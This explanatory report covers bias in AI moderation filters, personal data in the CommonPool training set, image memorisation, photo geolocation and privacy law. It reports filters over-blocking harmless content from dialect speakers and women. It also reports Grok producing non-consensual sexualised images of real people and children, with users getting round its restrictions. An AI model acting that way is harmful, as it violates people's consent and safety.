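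No native speakers wrote or checked the dialect prompts, which is the study's main weakness. The team had another model translate them back into standard English, and an automated judge found the same content in 98.5% of pairs. The meaning probably survived, but the dialect may still be a caricature. One prompt, for instance, has light "comin' through da window". People who speak a dialect may use fewer of its features when they type a request for a picture, so the real gaps could be smaller. The team also could not test the complete systems around commercial generators.

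### Why dialect affects the score

A classifier learns by reducing its errors on labelled examples, and it uses any feature that helps. If certain spellings or grammatical forms of a dialect appear more often in examples labelled offensive, the classifier also gives harmless text that contains them a higher offensiveness score. This pattern in the labels can arise because people labelled the dialect unfairly, or because the training data contains few harmless examples of it.

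Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found evidence of unfair labels in widely used datasets. Models trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Human labellers were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when they were told its dialect. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found the same bias in classifiers trained on five sets of Twitter data.

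*Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated African American English as more toxic and anti-Black language as less toxic. A filter that learns from their labels could therefore wrongly block what Black users write and let through language that attacks them.

In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) used adversarial training to discourage a classifier from relying on signs of dialect. This substantially reduced false positives on African American English with little effect on overall performance. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial text moderation services and found that they often treated words such as "black" as signs of hate. The services wrongly flagged content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, but missed hate expressed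 indirectly, especially against LGBTQIA+ people.

Kim and colleagues tested whether a lack of dialect examples is enough to cause the problem. They trained a classifier of the same type as NSFW-T on standard English alone, and its false positive rates in standard English and the other dialects differed by 11.5 points on average. When 1% of the training prompts (about 40) were in dialect, the gap almost disappeared. With 0.5%, it was 5.2 points.

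For such scarce data, the team tried group-balanced training, which fills each small batch of training examples with about equal numbers from every group, here each combination of dialect and label. The rare examples therefore come up more often. This reduced the gap from 5.2 to 3.0 points, and a further method that concentrates on the worst-served group reduced it only to 2.9.

Results varied so much between the ten training runs that the improvement from 5.2 to 3.0 could be due to chance. The evidence for adding a few dialect examples is stronger, but adding them may help less in practice. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections, and most of the classifiers reached nearly 100% accuracy, which suggests that the two kinds of prompt were unusually easy to tell apart.

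### Women's bodies and skin tone

Image filters can rely on surface features too. In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) ran three filters for explicit images on about 11,000 web photographs of people, all of which they treated as harmless. The table shows the false positive rates.

| Filter | Women | Men | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
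| LAION's classifier | 18.5% | 0.7% | 8.4% | 1.9% |
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 5.5% | 4.1% | 5.2% | 1.6% |
| NSFW-CNN | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

Most of the women whose pictures LAION's classifier flagged were doing ordinary things, such as eating or playing sports. Maps of which parts of a picture most affected the score highlighted women's faces, in one case next to a man showing much more skin. The classifier may have learned to treat a female face as a sign of pornography. On a second set of photographs, the gap was smaller, with 5.1% of women and 0.8% of men flagged. NVIDIA's *NSFW Classifier*, a guide for people who clean image datasets, offers what appears to be the same classifier.

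The results for skin tone need more caution, because the sample included only about 1,000 photographs of people with darker skin. Leu and colleagues also did not measure recall, partly because of the ethical problems of collecting explicit images. A low false positive rate for darker skin might mean that the filters classify these photographs more accurately, or that they respond less to darker skin and would also miss explicit images more often.

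Comparing only nudes helps separate the effect of gender from that of the amount of clothing. In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) ran three classifiers on 3,173 artworks and counted every flag as a mistake. One classifier flagged 8.3% of female nudes and 5.5% of male nudes, and another flagged 7.7% and 4.5%. The third flagged about 35% of both.

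The bias can go against men or women. *Architecture Matters* (Zawadzka and Głomb, 2026) compared similar classifiers with vision-language models on photographs from the collection Leu and colleagues used. Two models were stricter with pictures of men and two with pictures of women, and reasoning did not consistently reduce the gap.

Filters sometimes misjudge medical images. The Guardian tested commercial tools on US National Cancer Institute pictures showing how to examine a breast. According to an extract in The Living Library, Microsoft's tool rated one picture "explicitly sexual in nature" with 82% confidence, and Amazon's classified it as explicit nudity.

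No one seems to have made comparable measurements for religious dress, such as headscarves or turbans. Hartmann and colleagues' findings about text on Jewish and Muslim people are a reason to test image filters for this, but they don't show that image filters make the same mistakes.

### Other languages and cultures

Sabadin and colleagues ran five open text filters on sentences in eleven languages. The harmless sentences resembled hate, for example because they quoted it to condemn it, while the hateful ones contained no slurs or swearing. A simple list of offensive words wrongly flagged 53% of the harmless sentences in English, 4% in Arabic and none in Hindi written in Latin letters. But it also missed every hateful sentence in Arabic and Hindi, so its low false positive rates in those languages don't show that it treated their speakers best.

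PolyGuard, a guard model trained in all eleven languages, flagged 69% of the harmless sentences in Arabic, more than in any other language, and missed 16% of the hateful ones, compared with under 1% in English. Larger models don't necessarily solve this. Across nine languages, the average AUC rose from 0.65 for a small version of Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for a larger one, but in Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54.

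These error rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the sentences were difficult and the guard models were built to judge requests to chatbots. Two of the three researchers work for a company that builds moderation systems. The researchers propose detecting what a message does, such as asking a child to keep a secret, instead of which words it contains, but they have not tested such a filter.

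Filters can also miss more harmful content in regional varieties of languages other than English. Kim and colleagues found that OpenAI's service caught 31.9% of harmful image prompts in standard German but 24.1% in Bavarian. It caught 27.7% in standard Arabic and 25.2% in Egyptian Arabic.

A rule that is the same for every language can still have unequal effects. In *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, Subasi and Chudziak (2026) rebuilt a published classifier for TikTok videos. It combines a clip's speech and on-screen writing, splits the text into pieces and uses only the first 64. Because the software splits Vietnamese and English differently, the classifier uses a smaller share of the text from a Vietnamese clip than from an English one.

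The team found no significant gap between language groups in the classifier's final decisions, but this is weak evidence of equal treatment. The smallest group, clips whose language the software could not identify, included only 12 safe clips. The classifier wrongly flagged two of them (17%), and one more mistake would have raised the rate to 25%. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that about 200 cases per group are needed to detect that one group has an error rate of 20% when the others have 10%.

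A filter can also miss harm in a language it handles well, because a gesture or symbol that is ordinary elsewhere may be a serious insult in one region. *CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2026) collected descriptions of scenes with such gestures or symbols, which native speakers confirmed were harmful in their region. AI judges with information about the region rated the harm at 7.74 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.92 for a judge without it. For content that is harmful everywhere, the ratings were almost the same. A single global standard may therefore give less protection to people whose symbols the model doesn't recognise.

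### Which errors should be equal

Even a developer who wants to treat groups equally has to choose what to make equal. If base rates differ between two groups, a filter generally cannot have the same recall, false positive rate and precision for both. In this made-up example, the filter has 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate for each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,000 | 1,000 |
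| Harmful items | 200 | 40 |
| Harmful items flagged | 160 | 32 |
| Harmless items flagged | 40 | 48 |
| Precision | 80% | 40% |

A filter's precision depends partly on the base rate, the share of content that is harmful. If recall and the false positive rate are the same for two groups, precision is lower for the group with a smaller share of harmful content, unless the filter never flags harmless items or never catches harmful ones.

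Raising precision for group B to 80% without losing recall would mean wrongly flagging only 8 of its 960 harmless items, a false positive rate of 0.8%, compared with 5% for group A. The developer could instead use a higher threshold for group B, but that would probably lower recall. Separate thresholds also require identifying each item's group, and software that predicts a user's dialect will sometimes be wrong.

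The choice should depend on what happens after a flag. If a prompt filter only blocks a request, equal false positive rates give people with harmless requests the same chance of a refusal. If a flag leads to an account ban, precision matters more, because 60% of the bans in group B would be mistaken, compared with 20% in group A. For images of child abuse, equal recall is especially important, since a missed image may mean nobody helps the child. Equality alone is not enough in any of these cases, because a developer can close a gap by making the filter worse for the group it serves better.

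Labelling errors can also distort these comparisons. If labellers wrongly mark harmless posts in a dialect as offensive, the measured base rate for its speakers goes up, and some of the filter's false alarms count as correct flags. The filter's precision can then look high for the people whose posts it misjudges.

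## Personal information in training data

Whether a photograph violates someone's privacy often depends on facts outside the photograph. In their 2025 audit of CommonPool, Hong and colleagues describe a picture of a high school student at an LGBTQ+ event, with the student's name in the caption. The student had given an interview and supplied the picture for a news article, agreeing to appear there by name. Including the picture and name in an AI training dataset may reveal the student's sexual orientation to people the student never agreed to tell.

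Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information, meaning a flow that follows the norms of the setting in which someone shared the information. Judging a flow requires knowing who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and on what terms the sender passes it on. A filter that examines a photograph and its caption can often identify the kind of information they contain, and sometimes whom they are about, but it usually cannot identify the sender, the recipient or the terms.

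Suppose an engineer posts a CV on a job site that anyone on the web can open, expecting employers to read it and use it to decide whom to hire. A recruiter who opens the CV follows these norms. If a dataset builder copies it, the CV goes to everyone who downloads the dataset and is used to train a model. The theory would probably count this second flow as a violation.

The judgment may differ for different details in the same CV. Hong and colleagues accept that people may reasonably expect their professional experience to be public, and an engineer looking for work may welcome any audience. People are less likely to expect or want this for their home address. Some CVs in the audit also gave the birth dates of the applicant's children or contact details for referees, who may not have known about the upload. The theory is also hard to apply when norms are unsettled, and hardly anyone had thought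 about AI training when many of these documents went online.

Copying personal details into one dataset also makes them easier to find. Details scattered across thousands of sites are partly protected because they are hard to find, which legal scholars call practical obscurity.

### What detection tools find and miss

A filter cannot check the terms on which someone shared a piece of information, so developers search for kinds of information that are usually sensitive. Pattern matching looks for text with a fixed format, such as a payment card number. Name recognition uses a trained model to label words as the names of people or places. Microsoft's Presidio tool combines both methods.

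Hong and colleagues ran Presidio, a tool for detecting personal information, on 12.8 million image-text pairs from CommonPool. It flagged names in about 1.3 million captions, addresses in 370,000 and government identity numbers in 4,100. Many of the flags were wrong, partly because the tool mistook random strings of digits or letters for identity or account numbers. Correct flags may also be harmless, since about 113,000 of the pairs mention celebrities. The personal information that the tool missed is harder to count. A caption such as "the only dentist on our island" can identify someone without containing a name or number, and the audit concentrated on English text.

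Much personal information is in the image itself, for example in a scan or screenshot. Optical character recognition (OCR) extracts this text so that Presidio can search it. Presidio flagged names in 3.3 million images this way, more than twice as many as in the captions. But OCR makes mistakes, particularly on low-quality images, and one misread digit can keep a number from matching the pattern Presidio searches for.

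Image files can also carry metadata, such as the time, the location and the camera owner's name, which many users don't realise they are sharing. These fields are easy to delete, but a visible street sign can still reveal where the picture was taken. CommonPool's download program instead stores the metadata alongside each image.

About 102,000 images in the sample had a location tag. Hong and colleagues examined 5,000 of these and found that 28.6% had precise coordinates. That implies about 29,000 such images in the sample and, at the same rate, 29 million in the full collection. Roughly 6% of the images with precise coordinates also had someone's full name in the metadata. The name may belong to the photographer rather than anyone in the picture, but a photographer's location can be private too.

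### The CommonPool audit

The team downloaded the smallest official version of CommonPool in April 2025. Its 12.8 million pairs are a random 0.1% of the full collection. Because the tools made so many mistakes, in its main searches the team used them only to find candidates, which it then checked by hand, and it counted the ones it could confirm.

To find CVs, the team searched the text extracted from images for words such as "resume" and "cover letter". This produced 3,770 results, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded. Of those, 805 (22%) showed a legible CV or cover letter that wasn't clearly fake. The team then looked for each applicant online and accepted a match if a public profile or news article with the same name shared at least three other details with the document, such as a city, job title or graduation year. It found such matches for 168 CVs.

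The full collection is 1,000 times as large as the sample, so the best estimate is

168 × 1,000 = 168,000

Another random sample would have given a somewhat different count. For rare items, the count typically varies by about its square root, here 13. An ordinary 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far in each direction, which, scaled up, gives a range of roughly 143,000 to 193,000. Because Hong and colleagues made several estimates, they widened each interval, which gave 136,000 to 200,000. Their headline figure of "at least 136,000" is the lower end of that wider interval.

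The interval accounts only for random sampling error. The search missed CVs that didn't contain the chosen words, and the team couldn't trace applicants whose profiles were private, so the true number of images is probably higher. But the number of applicants could be smaller than the estimate, which counts images, because 20 of the 168 CVs had duplicates on image-hosting sites.

Of the 168 CVs, 112 gave a physical address, 11 of which were labelled as home addresses. Some CVs listed a religion, a disability, a criminal record or a passport number. Most came from sites that host or share images: 54 from a Bing address, 53 from Pinterest and 27 from SlideShare. Many may therefore have been shared outside job applications before anyone collected them for AI.

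The team also found passports, driving licences, US social security numbers, and credit cards with names and security codes, but gave no overall estimate for these documents. One social security number appeared in a military document that its owner had apparently posted on social media. CommonPool's copy came from a different site, so deleting the original post would not have removed it.

Searches for children's information found passports, birth certificates and a picture of an unconscious child in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and condition in the caption. Such pictures often came from news articles or blogs, and a parent may have agreed to their use there. The team also checked 315 images from websites certified under US programmes for protecting children's privacy, and only 14 showed a child's face.

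| What the team counted | Count | Estimate for all of CommonPool |
|---|---|---|
| CVs of traceable people | 168 in 12.8 million pairs | 136,000 to 200,000 |
| Images from certified children's sites | 315 in 12.8 million pairs | 272,000 to 358,000 |
| Images with real faces but no blurring | 854 in 100,000 images | 100 to 119 million |

### Why blurring misses faces

To find faces that CommonPool's detector had missed, the team ran a second detector, Amazon Rekognition, on 100,000 random images. In 1,445 of them, Rekognition found at least one face and CommonPool's detector found none. People checked these images and found that 854 showed a real human face, 357 showed drawings and 234 were false alarms. The 854 images are less than 1% of the sample, but the same share of the full collection would be more than 100 million images. The true number is probably higher, because the check couldn't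 count faces that both detectors missed.

Most of the missed faces were small, covering less than 400 pixels, or about 20 by 20. Many would be hard to recognise, but plenty were clear. Of the 854 images, 52 gave a name in the picture or caption, and 48 showed a child who was clearly under 13. At that rate, CommonPool would contain about six million images in which a young child's face stays visible. The missed faces also tended to be darker than the detected ones. This could reflect poor lighting or a bias related to skin tone, but the team didn't separate the two.

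Blurring is optional because CommonPool's builders did not distribute the pictures and so could not blur them. Users can blur faces on their own computers with the published coordinates of every detected face, but someone who wants to collect faces can use the same coordinates to cut them out. Detecting faces during the download would avoid publishing the coordinates, but every user would need more computing time.

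Blurring a face may not hide a person's identity, because hair, posture or another photograph can still reveal it. The team also found 142 pairs that linked a full name to a person's sexual orientation, religion, race or ethnicity. Of these, 139 showed a face, and CommonPool's detector had marked faces in 119. Blurring would hide those faces but leave the names and sensitive details in the text.

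### Opting out

Filters lack information about consent, so opt-out systems rely on people to supply it. Hugging Face, which distributes CommonPool, works with the company Spawning AI, whose tool lets people search for their data and ask for its removal. But people first have to suspect that they are in the dataset, and removing an entry doesn't affect copies that others have already downloaded or models they have trained.

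Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated programs which pages to avoid. Common Crawl follows these instructions, but CommonPool uses Common Crawl archives from 2014 to 2022, and many sites added restrictions on AI only later. By default, the program that downloads CommonPool's images ignores robots.txt. It skips individual images that carry a similar tag, so an owner who wants to keep it out has to tag every image.

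In April 2025, 21.4% of the links in the sample no longer worked. In 19% of these failures, the server returned a permission error. Some of those images still opened in a browser, which suggests that the site was blocking the download program. One website that accounts for about 50 million of CommonPool's entries now shows a login page. The captions remain in the table in all these cases.

### When removal affects what remains

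Hong and colleagues warn that removing some personal information can make a model memorise more of what is left. The finding comes from *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* (Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues, 2025), which examined what happens when a developer trains a language model on additional data or retrains it after deleting some of the original data.

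Adding data can cause a similar problem. In what the team calls assisted memorisation, a model does not output someone's details at one stage of training but does after further training on other people's details.

Developers still have reason to filter, because a model retrained from scratch cannot memorise an item that was not in its training data. But a developer who removes 90% of the addresses cannot assume that 90% fewer will leak, and should test the new model. These experiments used text, so they don't show whether removal has the same side effect in image generators, which can also reproduce training pictures.

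### Is public information exempt?

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, even if it is on a public website. Anyone who uses this information needs a legal basis, such as consent or a "legitimate interest" that people's rights do not outweigh. Sensitive categories, such as health and religion, have stricter rules. One exception to these stricter rules covers information that people have clearly made public themselves, but a photograph posted by someone else does not qualify.

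The privacy laws of California and Oregon exclude "publicly available" information, which includes government records, material in widely distributed media and information that people have made public themselves. A CV that an engineer posts on an open website would probably be exempt in both states but protected in the EU. If a recruiter leaked the same CV, the exemption should not apply.

Hong and colleagues argue that these exemptions don't cover mass scraping. Both laws require a company to have reasonable grounds to believe that the person lawfully made the information public, and a program that copies billions of items never checks how each one got online. A company could reply that the lack of a login or other restriction is usually reasonable grounds. The team also proposes amending state laws to exclude indiscriminately scraped data from the exemption, which suggests that the present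 wording doesn't clearly exclude it.

The laws also differ in who they cover. California's applies to businesses above certain sizes, so it probably doesn't cover the academics who compiled CommonPool, but it would cover a large company that trains on it. Oregon's has no revenue threshold and includes nonprofits, but only covers organisations that handle many residents' data. The GDPR has no size limit and can apply to companies outside the EU that offer services to people in the EU or monitor them. All three give people a right to have their data deleted, which is hard to do when one person's pictures are scattered among billions.

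### The European position in late 2026

In July, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, published *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft interpretation of current law. The public could comment until 30 October. According to a summary by the law firm Sidley, *What Do the European Data Protection Board's Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026), the guidelines also apply to organisations that reuse datasets scraped by others. This would include companies that train on CommonPool.

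According to another law firm, Reed Smith, the guidelines treat consent as generally unworkable for scraping on this scale and legitimate interest as the main alternative. Developers must still publish a detailed notice and let people opt out before collection. *Regulating the Irreversible*, an article in the National Law Review (2026), notes that the regulators acknowledge that developers may not know what they have collected and cannot easily make a model unlearn it.

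The law may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital rules. One new article would state that developers can rely on legitimate interest to train AI on personal data. The EDPB and the EU's own data protection supervisor said in a joint opinion in February 2026 that the article was unnecessary, according to the slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. In April, the member states also rejected the article in a draft, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*.

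The member states then changed their minds, and the position they agreed on 21 October includes a version of the article. It also drops the Commission's plan to narrow the definition of personal data, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German analysis, sensitive data could be present in a training set only incidentally, and a developer who found it would have to delete it. If deletion was technically impossible, the developer would have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. In practice, a developer could do this only for data that its detection tools recognise.

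Critics and supporters disagree about how much protection would remain. The privacy group noyb, in *AI* (2026), argues that the text would make companies' interests override people's rights almost automatically, and that the safeguards it mentions already apply under existing law. But KIberblick says developers would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people affected. People would also keep a right to object, but they could use it only if they knew a developer had their data.

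None of this is law yet, and the existing GDPR applies until a new text passes. Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the European Parliament expected to settle its position in February 2027, after which it must negotiate with the member states. In November 2026, a coalition of campaign groups urged legislators not to sacrifice citizens' rights for simplification, in an appeal published by LDH as *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026).

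### Scale or consent

Developers mainly defend their use of web data by pointing to its scale. Nobody could ask permission from everyone who appears in 12.8 billion image-text pairs, and European regulators accept in their draft that consent is rarely practical. Critics see the scale as a reason to collect less. The GDPR requires developers to limit personal data to what they need, and a general image model has no obvious need for 136,000 CVs.

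Open datasets also have research value. Because CommonPool was public, outsiders could audit it, which they cannot do with the undisclosed data behind many commercial models. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that audits like theirs might make developers more secretive. CommonPool's builders intended it for academic work, warned that it very likely contained sensitive data and advised against using it to train deployed models. But this advice gives the people in the pictures little protection, because the licence allows commercial use and, by the time of the audit, people had downloaded the DataComp datasets, which include CommonPool and smaller subsets, 2.2 million times.

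The dataset's builders found that blurring faces barely affects CLIP-style models, which is a good argument for blurring. But the finding may not hold for image generators, which have to learn how to draw faces.

Hong and colleagues would prefer developers to ask people before including their data. They point to Common Voice, a Mozilla project in which volunteers record their own speech. Contributors know what they are joining and can decide what to share, but such a project grows only as fast as people volunteer. Consent can also be incomplete, since an engineer who donates a CV cannot agree on behalf of the referees named in it.

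The team's other example is Common Corpus, a collection of two trillion tokens, or pieces of text, that are either free of copyright or permissively licensed. It shows that developers can build large collections without ignoring permission. But the copyright owner grants the licence, and may not be the person the material is about. For example, a photographer can license a portrait without asking the person in it.

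## Personal information in what models produce

A model can expose someone even if its developer had permission to use every picture in the training data. It may reproduce a training image, such as a portrait. It may infer something private, such as where someone lives, from a photograph a user supplies. Or it may make a new picture of a real person doing something they never did.

Training-data filtering works well against reproduction, because a model trained from scratch cannot copy a picture it was not trained on. It does almost nothing to stop a model from inferring personal information, because inference relies on general knowledge of the world. It only partly limits new pictures of real people, because a filter can make a generator worse at drawing nudity, but users can still upload a picture of someone's face.

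### Copies of training images

Memorisation means that a model stores particular training items closely enough to reproduce them. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Carlini, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) was the first large study to extract training pictures from image generators. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) cites it as evidence that generators can reproduce some training examples exactly or almost exactly.

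OpenAI had already noticed the problem in the predecessors of DALL·E 2. It generated pictures for 50,000 prompts from its training data, sorted them by how closely each resembled the original image, and checked the top matches by hand. A few hundred of the pictures, less than 1%, were copies. Almost all the copies were simple graphics, and every one had near-duplicates in the training data. For example, the same drawing of a clock might appear several times, each showing a different hour.

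A simplified case shows why repetition matters. When a diffusion model starts a picture, it has only noise, which gives no hint of the finished image. The guess with the smallest average squared error is then the average of all the training images that have the prompt as their caption. Suppose 500 different images share a caption, and the dataset also contains 500 copies of one more image with that caption. The repeated image's share of the average is

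copies / (copies + other images) = 500 / (500 + 500) = 1/2

If the image appeared only once, its share would be 1/501. Because it is repeated, the first step moves the picture strongly towards it, which makes that image an even better guess at the next step.

By this formula, a lone image with a unique caption, such as a private person's full name, has a share of 1. That person is usually protected because the picture came up too rarely in training for the model to store it. Each time an image comes up, the model's parameters shift slightly to reduce the error on it, and later images can undo much of the effect of a single shift. Copies on other websites weaken this protection, and some of the CVs in CommonPool had such copies.

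### Removing near-duplicates

OpenAI decided to keep only one image from each group of near-duplicates. Comparing every image with every other would have taken hundreds of quadrillions of comparisons, so OpenAI sorted the images into 1,024 clusters of similar pictures and looked for duplicates only within each cluster. If the clusters are about equal in size, this reduces the work roughly a thousandfold. On a small part of the data, the method found 85% of duplicate pairs, missing those whose two images were in different clusters.

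Clustering a different random sample of the images puts the cluster boundaries in different places, so OpenAI made five clusterings and compared each image with the other images in its cluster in each one. This found 97% of the pairs. If each clustering had independently missed 15%, all five together would have missed fewer than 1 pair in 10,000. They missed 3%, so different clusterings seem to separate some of the same pairs.

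Removing the duplicates cut the dataset by almost a quarter. OpenAI worried that this would harm the model, since pictures of a clock showing different times might help it learn to draw a particular time. But human evaluators slightly preferred the model trained on the smaller dataset. When OpenAI repeated its test with 50,000 prompts, it found no copies. It also compared each generated picture with the whole training set, in case the model had copied an image that belonged to a different prompt, and again found none.

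Even with no copies in 50,000 attempts, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 17,000, at 95% confidence. OpenAI also seems to have generated one picture per prompt, while someone who wants a copy can run the same prompt many times. The original copies were mostly simple graphics, so the test is weaker evidence about photographs of people.

Deduplication leaves one copy of each picture, so it doesn't help someone who wants to be removed from the dataset. It also keeps different photographs of the same person, and a model may learn the person's face from these without copying any one picture.

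Researchers are still looking for better remedies. *You Don't Need All That Attention* describes methods that act during training and others that make a trained model forget particular images. Its own method acts during generation, steering the picture away from the training image associated with the prompt. Safe Latent Diffusion similarly steers pictures away from unwanted subjects. If the steering is too strong, the picture can lose its structure or stop matching the prompt.

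The text encoder, as well as the training images, may affect how much a model copies. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) attributes copying to the numbers that CLIP produces from the prompt, and *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models* (2026) proposes strengthening the text's influence on the picture. Outsiders would find it hard to measure how often a commercial generator copies, because they need the original to recognise a copy and companies rarely publish their training data.

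### Inferring facts from a photograph

A vision-language model can reveal information that is in neither its training data nor the user's question, such as where a photograph was taken. Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, tested 25 models on four sets of photographs. The models did poorly on generic street scenes but reached 61% accuracy on pictures like those people post on social media. This difference is bad for privacy because social media pictures are more likely to show a particular person's life.

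*Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study in which OpenAI's o3 inferred the locations of highly private photographs far more accurately than non-experts did. Giving the model clues about the context made it even more accurate.

Such clues are often in the text posted with a picture. *AI Knows Where You Are* (Wang, Shao and Kim, 2025) tested how well models could locate Korean street views shown alone, with a functional caption, or with a caption that revealed more, as a careless post might. The revealing captions improved accuracy substantially, and the type of input mattered more than the model's size or design. The models also tended to guess major cities, so they may be less of a threat to someone in a small town. These results are all from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, so current ones are probably more accurate.

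Filtering the training data does little to stop models from working out where a photograph was taken. *GeoShield* (2025) notes that vision-language models are good at this without being explicitly trained to do it. They can learn what road signs, roofs and trees look like in different countries from ordinary pictures that there is no privacy reason to remove. Deleting someone's own photographs from the training data doesn't help either, because the user supplies the photograph to be located. Filtering also does little to protect other private facts that a photograph can reveal. A medicine box on a shelf may suggest an illness, and a lanyard may identify an employer.

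An output filter that searches for names or numbers may miss an answer that reveals where someone lives. Suppose a user uploads a picture of a stranger on a balcony, and the assistant replies that it shows the third floor of the building opposite the old tram depot. The reply contains no name, telephone number or identity number, but it could lead someone to the stranger's home. A stricter filter that blocked every description of a place would also stop the assistant from telling a tourist which cathedral is in a holiday picture.

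Developers can instead train an assistant to decline by fine-tuning it on examples in which a user asks who a stranger is and the correct reply is a refusal. This is easiest when the request is clearly a problem, such as asking for someone's name from their face. But a request to work out where a picture was taken could come from a stalker, an aid worker or a journalist checking a report. Grainge and colleagues list disaster response among the benefits of the technology. As a compromise, the assistant could name landmarks and cities but not private homes, though it would have to recognise the difference.

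*GeoShield* proposes protecting the photograph instead, by making small changes to its pixels that mislead models about where it was taken. Whoever posts the photograph has to make these changes, which can't protect copies that are already online.

### The Grok episode

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok had an account on X and posted the results publicly. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* (2026) points out that ordinary photographs people had put online were enough. Removing those people from Grok's training data would therefore not have protected them. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which three teenagers in Tennessee allege that abusers used one plaintiff's school yearbook and homecoming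 pictures.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. They estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. They used two AI models to make the estimate, one of them apparently OpenAI's moderation service, and checked a selection by hand. That service missed most sexual images in the test by Giakoumoglou and colleagues, so the estimate may well be too low.

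The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that researches online hate and disinformation, examined 20,000 random Grok images and classified about 65% as sexualised, using a broad definition that included people in swimwear. It found 101 sexualised images of children in the sample and estimated that there were more than 23,000 overall. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports this as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The true number could be lower, because sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 18,000 to 28,000, and some sexualised images may not meet the legal definition of abuse material.

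X introduced restrictions in stages, and reporters kept finding gaps in them. The table combines findings from Conger and colleagues with those from an Associated Press report published by PBS, *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Restriction | What Grok could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January | X limited image creation by Grok to paying users | Make the same pictures for those users |
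| 14 January | X said it had blocked Grok's account from editing real people into revealing clothing, and would block illegal content by location | On 15 January, edit pictures for free users through a button on X and on Grok's own website and app |
| By 22 January | Grok's account largely ignored requests for bikinis | Put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits; make sexual images privately on the app and website |

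The restriction of 14 January covered only one of several ways to access the tool. A prompt or output filter protects people only if it covers every way to access the generator. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June the magazine Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual images of celebrities and an American politician still accessible on Grok's website. Old images remaining online don't prove that Grok would still make new ones, but Clubic also reports that people were openly sharing ways around the restrictions.

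The extent to which this was a filtering failure is disputed. In November, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, alleging that Grok's weak safeguards were a deliberate way to attract users. The accounts above include no court ruling that confirms this. But Grok had a "spicy mode" that allowed explicit content, so at least some of its permissiveness was a product decision rather than a classifier error.

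### Why a nudity filter is not enough

Many of the pictures contained no nudity. Computer Weekly (2026) cites a study in which the research group AI Forensics found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images it examined from the last week of December. Of these images, 81% showed people presenting as women. Nudity filters are meant to allow bikinis, and a stricter filter would also block pictures from swimwear shops and holidays. The leotards in Grok's images also suggest that any list of forbidden clothes would have to keep growing.

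A filter that examines only the finished picture, however accurate, cannot determine whether the person shown agreed to it. Suppose a woman posts a photograph of herself on a beach, and someone else edits her office portrait until it matches that photograph exactly. A classifier gives identical files identical scores, so it has to pass both or block both, even though she agreed to only one.

A system that can also see the original photograph and the request can detect that an edit removes clothing from a real person. But it can't determine whether that person consented, since a shopper may want to see how a swimsuit would look on her. X avoided this problem with its rule of 14 January by forbidding such edits for everyone, which is probably the simplest way to protect people. The alternative is to collect consent separately, for example by asking the person shown to confirm it from a verified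 account. A company would then have to match faces with consent records, which means processing more personal information.

Filtering the training data would probably have helped only with the most explicit pictures, because a generator can learn to draw swimwear from harmless photographs and then show a real person wearing it.

### Laws on intimate images

The main US law, the Take It Down Act, applies once someone publishes an image. The act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images, real or synthetic, without consent (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2026). Since 19 May 2026, platforms that carry users' content must also let people report such images. They must remove the image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), which enforces the rules for platforms.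 A platform that fails to comply faces a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation (Orrick, *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online*, 2026).

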